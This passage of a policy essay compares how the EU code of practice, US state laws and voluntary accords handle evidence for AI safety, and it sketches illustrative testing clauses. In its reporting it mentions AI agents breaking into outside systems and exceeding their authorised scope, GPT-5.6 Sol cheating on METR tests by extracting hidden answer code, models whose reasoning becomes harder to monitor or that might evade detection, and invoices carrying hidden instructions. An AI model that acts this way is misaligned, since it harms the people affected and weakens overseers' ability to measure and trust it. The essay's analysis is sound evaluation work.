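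The requirements for the report are strongest on when its evidence stops being valid. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, as a good safety case does. The developer must update it if one of those conditions occurs, the model gains new tools or abilities, a serious incident happens, or better tests become available. If the developer deliberately makes a change that undermines the justification, it must complete a new assessment before users get the changed model. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

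The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model is released, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it first. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 working days late, as long as the developer provides an interim version without delay. Millions of people could therefore be using a model before any regulator has read the evidence for its safety. The public receives a summary at most, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

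### Models shown to be as safe as an earlier one

Developers release many small updates, and repeating every test for each of them would cost a lot and reveal little. The code therefore has a shortcut for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which works much like equivalence in building codes. The developer compares the new model with a reference model and must show three things for the risk in question:

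- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that meets these conditions needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

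The reference is one weak point, as it is with building materials. A reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but the code also accepts any model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Some of those older models never had such an assessment. But they were much less capable than the models of late 2026, so they could serve as a reference for few new frontier models.

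A greater weakness is that small differences can add up. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and the definition doesn't clearly prevent a model approved this way from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of six successive versions solved one more hacking task than the last, no single gain would look important, but the sixth version would solve 20 tasks, compared with 14 for the original reference. Requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that had a full outside evaluation would prevent this.

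If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, independent outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

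Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes such requests as legally binding. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". His account is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model developers before the authorities. He adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

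In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. At that point the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine. It can fine a company with inadequate safeguards up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

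These incidents happened during testing, which also exposed a gap in the law. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, argue that this leaves people unprotected during testing. A Commission spokesman replied in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Signatories of the code agreed to assess risks throughout development, but that agreement is voluntary.

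The AI Office may also struggle to judge the evidence it receives. The New Indian Express reports that the office has about 125 staff, a number Benifei considers far too low, and that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. The AI Office can run its own evaluation if the evidence in a report is insufficient, but it needs access to the model and people who know how to test it.

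### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model or have started such a training run. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before have stricter duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results.

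| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 (large developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The developer's own risk tiers | The developer's own thresholds |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Who sees the evidence | The AI Office sees the full report; the public may see a summary | The public sees the framework and a summary; a state office receives summaries of risks from internal use |
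| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The fines differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million.

Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own framework, even if no other law requires the measure it promised. This gives outsiders something definite to enforce, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to four weeks of outside testing risks a fine if it stops after three, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. The law also protects employees who report violations, and they may be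 the only people who know that a published claim is false.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, except that developers must write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an outside auditor. This addresses a weakness of SB 53, which relies on developers to be accurate in the summaries they publish. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a company ran the tests in its framework, but needs a criterion from outside that framework to judge whether the tests and thresholds were good enough.

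Two California laws from September 2026 concern the people who check the evidence: SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 with a registry of auditors. Like the inspectors' examination in California's early boiler rules, such measures can help keep unqualified people out of the job, but they don't settle what evidence a qualified auditor should accept.

### Promises that no law enforces

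Several companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and these frameworks defined levels of dangerous capability and safeguards for each. The European code and SB 53 built on this practice, which is partly why they let companies set the levels.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could still be valuable, depending on what the auditor may see, what counts as a failure and who is told about failures.

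The Dumfries House Principles, which followed on 4 December, are vaguer. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the ten principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles, and the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The principles support human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They require no evidence, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that a signatory had broken one.

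Government institutes work on the methods instead. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute began a programme on best practice, and NIST has a centre for AI standards, recently renamed CAISSI. Neither is a regulator, but if they publish good methods, the European code's "state of the art" clause could in practice oblige signatories to use them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three were working on the idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and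 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported, in September 2026, that they hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

The model for this body is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion matters because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The planned AI body would have no government supervisor, and the reports do not say what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. It could still be useful if it produced common tests, because the three companies could then no longer choose whichever tests suit them.

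### Who decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. A model with that fault might, when asked to repair one program, change another without permission. The law firm TLT (2026) attributes OpenAI's withdrawal of its next model to "alignment failures", meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended.

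The model had not met OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, set the pass mark and made the decision. The European code would have required OpenAI to keep the model off the EU market only if OpenAI itself had judged the risk unacceptable. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to do whatever it had promised in its framework.

As with hiring software, another company could have set a different pass mark. If a model exceeds its authority in four of 1,000 tasks, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.9 per cent. A company could release this model under a limit of 1 per cent but not under a limit of 0.5 per cent.

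OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company's own standards can prevent a release even when the delay is expensive. It is weaker evidence about how companies will behave in general, because OpenAI made it a few months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while politicians, regulators and reporters were watching closely. A smaller company, or OpenAI under less scrutiny, might have decided differently. Outsiders would probably not have known, because the public can't distinguish a model that narrowly passes a lenient internal test from one that easily passes a strict test.

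### Common thresholds, disclosure or no mandate

Supporters of binding rules point to the competitive pressure on companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for digital policy, told reporters that companies in a fierce global race may release products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch. With a common threshold, a careful company would no longer lose customers to one with a lower threshold. SaferAI, which signed an open letter on the subject, wants the AI Office to use its powers early and focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

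In November 2026, the Australian government announced mandatory standards for frontier developers, with independent evaluations, rapid reporting of incidents and a regulator to enforce them. The announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent entered a government health website without authorisation. OpenAI told the government only in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said which models the standards will cover or when they will start. It also has not said what evaluation result would be good enough.

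*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment, explains why governments might begin with disclosure. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, a problem the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety measures and publish the evidence, while public bodies check the claims and learn what a later law should contain. The report does not treat SB 53 as enough for the long term, and says California needs better evaluators and fuller reporting of incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both after finishing their work on it.

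This argument is convincing for numerical limits, since nobody can yet show that solving 20 hacking tasks is dangerous and solving 19 is not, but it is less convincing for the tests themselves. If each company publishes results from different tasks, with different tools and different amounts of elicitation, governments may still not know where to set a threshold after several years of disclosure. A law could require a shared set of tests first and set the pass mark later. This would produce the evidence that the Carnegie report calls for, in a form that regulators could compare.

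Some opponents of the current proposals worry more about who writes the rules than about whether there should be any. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. His company competes with the ones he criticises, but the concern is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can pay for weeks of outside testing, while a small rival may not be able to. The size thresholds in SB 53 partly address this, and the European code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports.

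Others reject mandates more broadly. President Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says that predictions of human extinction are not grounded in science. Nvidia earns its money from the companies that mandates would slow down. Huang is right that those predictions are uncertain, and it would be hard to defend a threshold based on them alone. But AI agents have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and a requirement to test for that behaviour can be justified without predicting extinction.

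## How could an evidence requirement for an AI system be written?

Most rules for AI products and frontier models let the developer set the pass mark. A standard that set its own would need wording precise enough that two assessors testing the same system would reach the same verdict. The two clauses below are illustrations that no standards body has proposed. One covers an AI agent that makes payments and can rely mostly on a sampling plan. The other covers help with dangerous laboratory work and requires an experiment with people. Both depend on scoring rules, and in one recent test the choice of rules changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

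### Fixing the scoring rules first

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried in June to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles long software tasks. It uses a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

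| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "critical" level for AI self-improvement.

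Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them if cheating counted as failure, but would need them under either of the other rules. A developer that could pick the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether its model needed the safeguards.

How to score a task on which a model cheated depends on the claim being tested. A buyer who wants to know whether the model does honest work should count the task as a failure. If a regulator testing for dangerous capabilities did the same, the model would look weaker and therefore safer, even though breaking into a test's hidden files takes skill. It would be safer in that case to close the loophole and rerun the task, or, if that is impossible, to count the original attempt as a success.

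Refusals raise the same problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, on the assumption that a model that declines a request might be able to carry it out. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible but objects that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

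The model's instructions also need to state the rules. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example from a hacking test. The old instructions limited the model to the information provided, although the testers thought it reasonable to download the target program's source code, as human researchers often do. The new instructions allow this but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code. NIST advises testers to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Otherwise, the score partly measures how each model interprets a vague instruction.

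### A clause for an agent that makes payments

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays bills and issues refunds for small businesses. An illustrative clause might read:

1. The developer claims that the agent makes an unauthorised payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.
2. The claim covers one version of the agent, with a stated model, instructions, tools and spending limit.
3. The assessor draws tasks at random from at least 100,000 requests that businesses sent to their accounts staff in the previous year. No business supplies more than 2 per cent of these requests, and the developer does not see the tasks before the test.
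4. Before the agent runs, two independent accountants list the payments that each request authorises, with the payee and the amount. Any other payment is unauthorised, even if the simulated bank blocks it. A task also fails if the agent alters the list, the bank's records or its own spending limit.
5. The developer chooses one of two plans in advance: 2,995 tasks with no failures, or 4,750 tasks with at most one. The agent attempts each task once.
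6. The agent must also complete at least 90 per cent of the tasks correctly.
7. The regulator assigns the assessor and pays it from a fee that it charges the developer. The developer can have confidential details removed from the report, but cannot change or block the findings. The report lists every earlier test that the agent failed.
8. The result lapses if anything named in point 2 changes, the developer sells the agent to a different kind of customer, the tasks leak, or the assessor finds a scoring error that could change the verdict. It also lapses if checks on the agent in use find more than 15 unauthorised payments in a batch of 10,000 tasks.

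With the list in point 4, nobody has to decide afterwards what a customer meant. The list includes amounts because an agent can pay the right supplier too much. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes using an AI system to check the records of agents in a customer-service test. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure across all the models. If the two accountants disagree about a request, a third should decide. The task should stay in the sample, because dropping unclear requests would remove the ones most likely to cause mistakes.

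Point 4 also covers tampering, because cheating that is too rare to change an ordinary score much still matters when the limit, as in this clause, is 0.1 per cent. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's AI centre, searched old test records for successful cheating. On two of the tests, each kind of cheating they found affected at least 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the records, and on a third the figure was 4.8 per cent.

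The tasks come from real requests because the claim is about the agent's future work, not one set of questions. ExecutiveGov reports that AI 800-3, a NIST publication on statistics, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed test from its accuracy on the wider population of questions, and says that the two need different calculations. Withholding the tasks from the developer is also practical. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that already tests models on data that nobody can use to train them.

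The pool of past requests includes some fraud, but not the new tricks that criminals will design for an AI agent, such as an invoice with hidden instructions. The claim therefore covers only ordinary work. A standard would need a separate clause for deliberate attacks, and the developer should not advertise this result as protection against them.

Both plans in point 5 give 95 per cent confidence, but the longer one rejects fewer good agents. An agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit would fail the longer test 8 per cent of the time and the shorter one 26 per cent of the time. The developer has to choose a plan in advance. Otherwise it could start with 2,995 tasks and switch to the longer plan after one failure, which would raise the chance of passing an agent exactly at the limit from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Repeatedly submitting new versions is a bigger loophole. If a developer submitted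 five versions, each exactly at the limit, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at least one passing. This is why the report lists earlier failures.

The Princeton researchers recommend running each task several times because an agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time. They used five runs per task. Repeated runs show whether failures are confined to certain tasks, which helps a developer fix them. For this claim, though, 2,995 different tasks are better evidence than 599 tasks run five times each, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

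Without point 6, an agent that refused every request would pass. The 90 per cent figure is a judgement about how useful the agent should be, and a committee could reasonably choose another.

The clause counts a wrong payment of €5 and one of €50,000 as the same failure. Princeton University warns in its comment that a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but does little harm. The spending limit is the simplest remedy. An inspector can check it without statistics, and raising the limit voids the result.

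METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why point 7 limits the developer's control over the report. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its text, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

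The figure of 15 in point 8 allows for chance. An agent exactly at the limit would average 10 unauthorised payments per batch of 10,000 tasks and would exceed 15 in about one batch in 20. An agent at a tenth of the limit would almost never exceed 15.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is the hardest number to defend. Under this limit, a business that makes 200 payments a week could have about ten unauthorised ones a year. Before choosing it, a committee should find out how often accounts staff make unauthorised payments on the same tasks, and whether businesses usually get the money back.

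### What a trial with novices can prove

Whether a model helps people do something dangerous depends on the people as well as the model, so a sampling plan can't show it. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

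Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, which means only that the trial did not detect an effect, though a standard might treat it as a pass. The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

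The trial was too small because success was much rarer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, which would have required 75 people per group. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a requirement counted "no significant difference" as a pass, a model that doubled those odds would pass nearly two times in three.

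The rule also rewards small trials. With ten people in each group, even three successes with the model and none without it would not be significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, using the usual two-sided test, a trial needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

people in each group. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent chance of detection. The formula gives 431, and a slightly more exact version gives about 434, nearly six times as many as in the real trial. Even then, a model that doubled the success rate would pass one time in five.

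The alternative is to require an *upper bound* on the effect. The developer has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model raises the success rate by less than a fixed amount. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, because a small trial usually has a wide range that extends past the limit. If the limit is 5 percentage points, a model that raises success from 5 to 10 per cent has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing, whatever the size of the trial. For a model that gives no help to pass 90 per cent of the time, each group needs about

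(1.645 + 1.28)² × (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² = 325 people

A model that raised the success rate from 5 to 7 per cent would pass about half the time in a trial of that size.

### A clause for dangerous laboratory work

An illustrative clause based on an upper bound might read:

1. The developer claims that the model raises the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks by less than 5 percentage points, compared with the internet alone.
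2. The claim covers one version of the model. Participants use it with its safeguards switched off and with the tools that customers will have.
3. Biosafety experts choose harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous work.
4. At least 390 people work in each of two groups, assigned at random, after 20 hours of training in the use of AI models. A smaller third group has an experienced human tutor.
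5. Before the trial, the assessor registers the tasks, the definition of success and the analysis. The people who judge the results do not know who is in which group.
6. The model passes if the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the difference, calculated by Newcombe's method, is below 5 points. This must be true for everyone who joined and also for those who attended at least 90 per cent of the sessions.
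7. The trial does not count if fewer than 3 per cent of the internet group succeed, or if the tutored group does not do significantly better than the internet group.
8. A research body that the developer does not choose runs the trial and gives the full results to a government institute.
9. The result lapses if the developer adds tools, or if a new version scores higher than the tested one on a hidden set of laboratory questions.

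The clause specifies a formula because the choice can determine whether a result passes. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the simplest formula gives an upper limit of 4.9 points, which would pass. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable when successes are few, gives 5.4, which would fail. This small trial came this close to the threshold only because the group with AI models happened to do slightly worse, so the clause also sets a minimum size. The figure of 390 allows for one in six participants dropping out, as in the real trial.

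How a trial counts dropouts also affects its result. Hong and colleagues counted them as people who did not complete the tasks, which is a cautious choice when researchers are trying to show that a model helps. But it makes the two groups look more alike, which favours a developer trying to show that the model doesn't help. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded when the trial counted everyone, a gap just short of significance. Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the gap was significant, so a developer free to choose would use the analysis that counts everyone.

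The tutored group shows whether the trial could have detected help of any kind. If even an experienced teacher makes no difference, the tasks are too hard or the time too short, and finding no help from the model means little. The minimum of 3 per cent has a similar purpose, because if only 1 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a limit of 5 points would allow a sixfold increase.

Training matters because a model will look harmless if people use it badly. Participants in the real trial had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with AI models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, so more training alone might not have changed the result.

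The clause's definition of success can miss partial help. In the real trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, even though few people in either group finished. Someone who completes more steps in eight weeks may finish in sixteen. A committee could apply a second limit to the number of steps completed, but it would have to decide how many extra steps amount to material help. The committee also has to justify the 5-point limit, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to novices is meaningful.

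Time is the biggest practical problem. The real trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers let participants use them. The clause requires the tested version to stay fixed, but a developer could have replaced it before the results were ready.

Under point 9, a cheaper test triggers a new trial, so that not every version needs one. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre, suggests what such a test might look like. It has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and the best models answer about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead says that it helps show how much a novice could gain from a model. But the questions measure only the model's answers. Hong and colleagues chose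 models that did well on such tests and still found no clear effect on people. A higher score is a good reason to run another trial, but it can't replace one. Point 9 requires each new version to be compared with the one in the trial, so that small gains can't add up unnoticed.

### What existing documents specify

No published document contains a complete clause of this kind, but several cover parts of one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. A report should state how many questions the test had, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards, and how uncertain the score is. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer registered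 those conditions beforehand. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body instead, and that body can confirm in the report that it has seen it.

STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could meet every point on the checklist with an easy test and a lenient threshold, but readers could see that it had done so. Others can also use the checklist to review reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the checklist with three frontier model reports, which companies had published a few months before STREAM appeared.

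NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January 2026, is voluntary guidance on testing. It covers how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Princeton researchers support the draft's advice that testers qualify their claims, but say it concentrates on what models can do. They want it to cover reliability as well, including whether an agent behaves the same way each time and how bad its failures are. In their study of 14 models, accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. A high score on an ordinary test is therefore poor evidence for the payments clause.

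A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is even more flexible. It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals. That should help a company learn about its own system, but two companies that follow the method may get results that can't be compared.

Testing bodies from ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain and the European Union, published shared advice for outside testers in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells testers to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, and to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. If they adjust the test along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect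 on the results. The document does not cover interpreting results, testing agents, testing how a model tends to behave, or trials with people. Both illustrative clauses therefore fall largely outside its scope, though it says many of its practices also suit agents.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published briefs on methods and thresholds for biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues cite its work as a sign that experts agree more about thresholds in this field than in many others. Hong and colleagues cite a forum brief when describing the lack of agreement on what counts as meaningful help. Both can be true, since people can agree that help for novices is the right thing to limit and still disagree about how much. The forum also helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

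### When experts do not agree on what would be enough

Both clauses depend on experts agreeing on what to measure, which they often can't do for very capable models. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Under a standard that set a maximum rate of misbehaviour, the same change would count as an improvement. More testing of the same kind would not settle a disagreement about whether a low rate is reassuring.

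A committee that knows of no sufficient evidence could decline to provide any route to approval, as the draft aviation standard does for machine learning in the most safety-critical functions. This is honest, and it gives developers a reason to fund research into better evidence. Under the EU AI Act, a provider can usually rely on its own technical solution instead of a harmonised standard, so the lack of a route in the standard wouldn't ban the system. It would if a law made compliance with the standard compulsory. The committee should therefore say openly that it knows of no sufficient evidence, because developers could read silence as permission. Companies will also press it to accept a weak method rather than none.

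Conditional approval allows limited use of a system while evidence accumulates. The payments agent could at first make payments of up to €100 on its own, with a person approving anything larger. It would lose its approval after six months unless it had passed the full test. This approach works when failures are small, easy to notice and reversible. It is a poor choice for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the first failure could be catastrophic. It doesn't work when a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

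If experts agree on what to measure but not on the threshold, a margin of safety can cover their disagreement. Suppose three experts think a model becomes dangerous at time horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours respectively. A cautious committee could take the lowest figure, halve it, and require the upper end of the measured range to stay below 10 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail, because its range extends to 40 hours even when cheating counts as failure. Some harmless models would fail too. A margin also needs a scale on which higher values are clearly worse, and METR's view of misbehaviour shows that such a scale may not exist.

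The least demanding option is to require disclosure without setting a pass mark. Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic when the technology changes so quickly. Lena proposes instead that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make judgement calls, and that each developer report what it decided at each point and why. Regulators could then compare companies and challenge unusual choices. But disclosure doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. Lena notes that OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway.

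The choice should depend mainly on whether people could undo the harm and whether experts disagree about a number or about the evidence itself. Conditional approval suits the payments agent. A margin suits help with laboratory work, where the measure is reasonably clear and a mistake could be irreversible. A committee should probably offer no certificate for now for a claim that a very capable model will never work against its developers, and should require disclosure. A legislature or regulator would still have to decide whether the developer may release the model.

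## Why can evidence that meets the standard still mislead?

A developer could fully comply with the illustrative payments clause and still get approval for an unsafe agent. The clause depends on the assumptions that the test tasks resemble real work, that the agent behaves the same way during the test and afterwards, and that the assessor reports what it finds. Each assumption has failed in an older industry, and the rules then changed, but only some of those changes would help with AI.

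### Grenfell Tower and tests of a different wall

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the walls with combustible insulation and panels of plastic between two thin sheets of aluminium. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products.

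Builders could rivet the panels, which Arconic made, flat to a frame or hang them from it as folded, shallow trays called cassettes. European fire classes run from A1, the best, to F. Classification reports from December 2014 put the riveted panel in class C and the cassette, the form used on Grenfell Tower, in class E. The inquiry found that Arconic had known for years how badly the cassettes burned and had concealed it from the market. Arconic denies concealing anything.

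Celotex supplied most of the insulation, which it had put through a large fire test in 2014. This test measures how flames spread up a complete outside wall, unlike the furnace test behind a one-hour rating. The inquiry found that the test wall contained extra fire-resisting boards at critical points, which Celotex did not mention when it advertised the result.

Builders could also avoid a test with a *desktop assessment*, in which a consultant gives a written opinion on whether an untested wall would pass. Inside Housing's *Kingspan used BRE report on failed test* describes evidence that the inquiry heard about another insulation maker, Kingspan. In March 2014, an eight-metre test wall failed when flames rose above its top after 43 minutes. The laboratory, BRE, did not normally write reports on failed tests, but it wrote one for Kingspan in which the only sign of the failure was an entry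 in a timeline. Kingspan used the report to help secure 29 desktop assessments, including three from BRE itself, and none of them mentioned the failure.

The government then banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing over 18 metres tall. The ban took effect on 21 December 2018, according to the *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments to Statutory Guidance* (2018) from MHCLG, Britain's housing ministry. Nobody may use a desktop assessment for the walls of these buildings. Such assessments remain legal elsewhere, but the people who write them must be competent and must refer to appropriate test data, according to the UK government's *Assessments in lieu of tests consultation impact assessment* (2018). Salus, a building-control firm, dates this guidance to 21 January 2019 in its notice *Approved Document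 B December 2018 edition*.

For tall buildings, the government in effect went back from test evidence to a prescriptive rule. An inspector checks what the wall is made of, and no test result can justify a combustible material. Rules for good desktop assessments were harder to write. Of those who answered MHCLG's questions, 84 per cent wanted to restrict the assessments, but only 39 per cent accepted its draft text on how to carry them out. Most critics wanted an outright ban.

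Either remedy could work for AI, within limits. A standard can require a developer to list every test it ran, including the failures, as the payments clause does. A similar rule for cladding would have exposed the cassette results, if companies had obeyed it. A ban requires a committee that already knows which designs are dangerous, so for AI it could cover only a few practices, such as connecting models to the live internet during training.

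### Benchmarks with faulty or leaked answers

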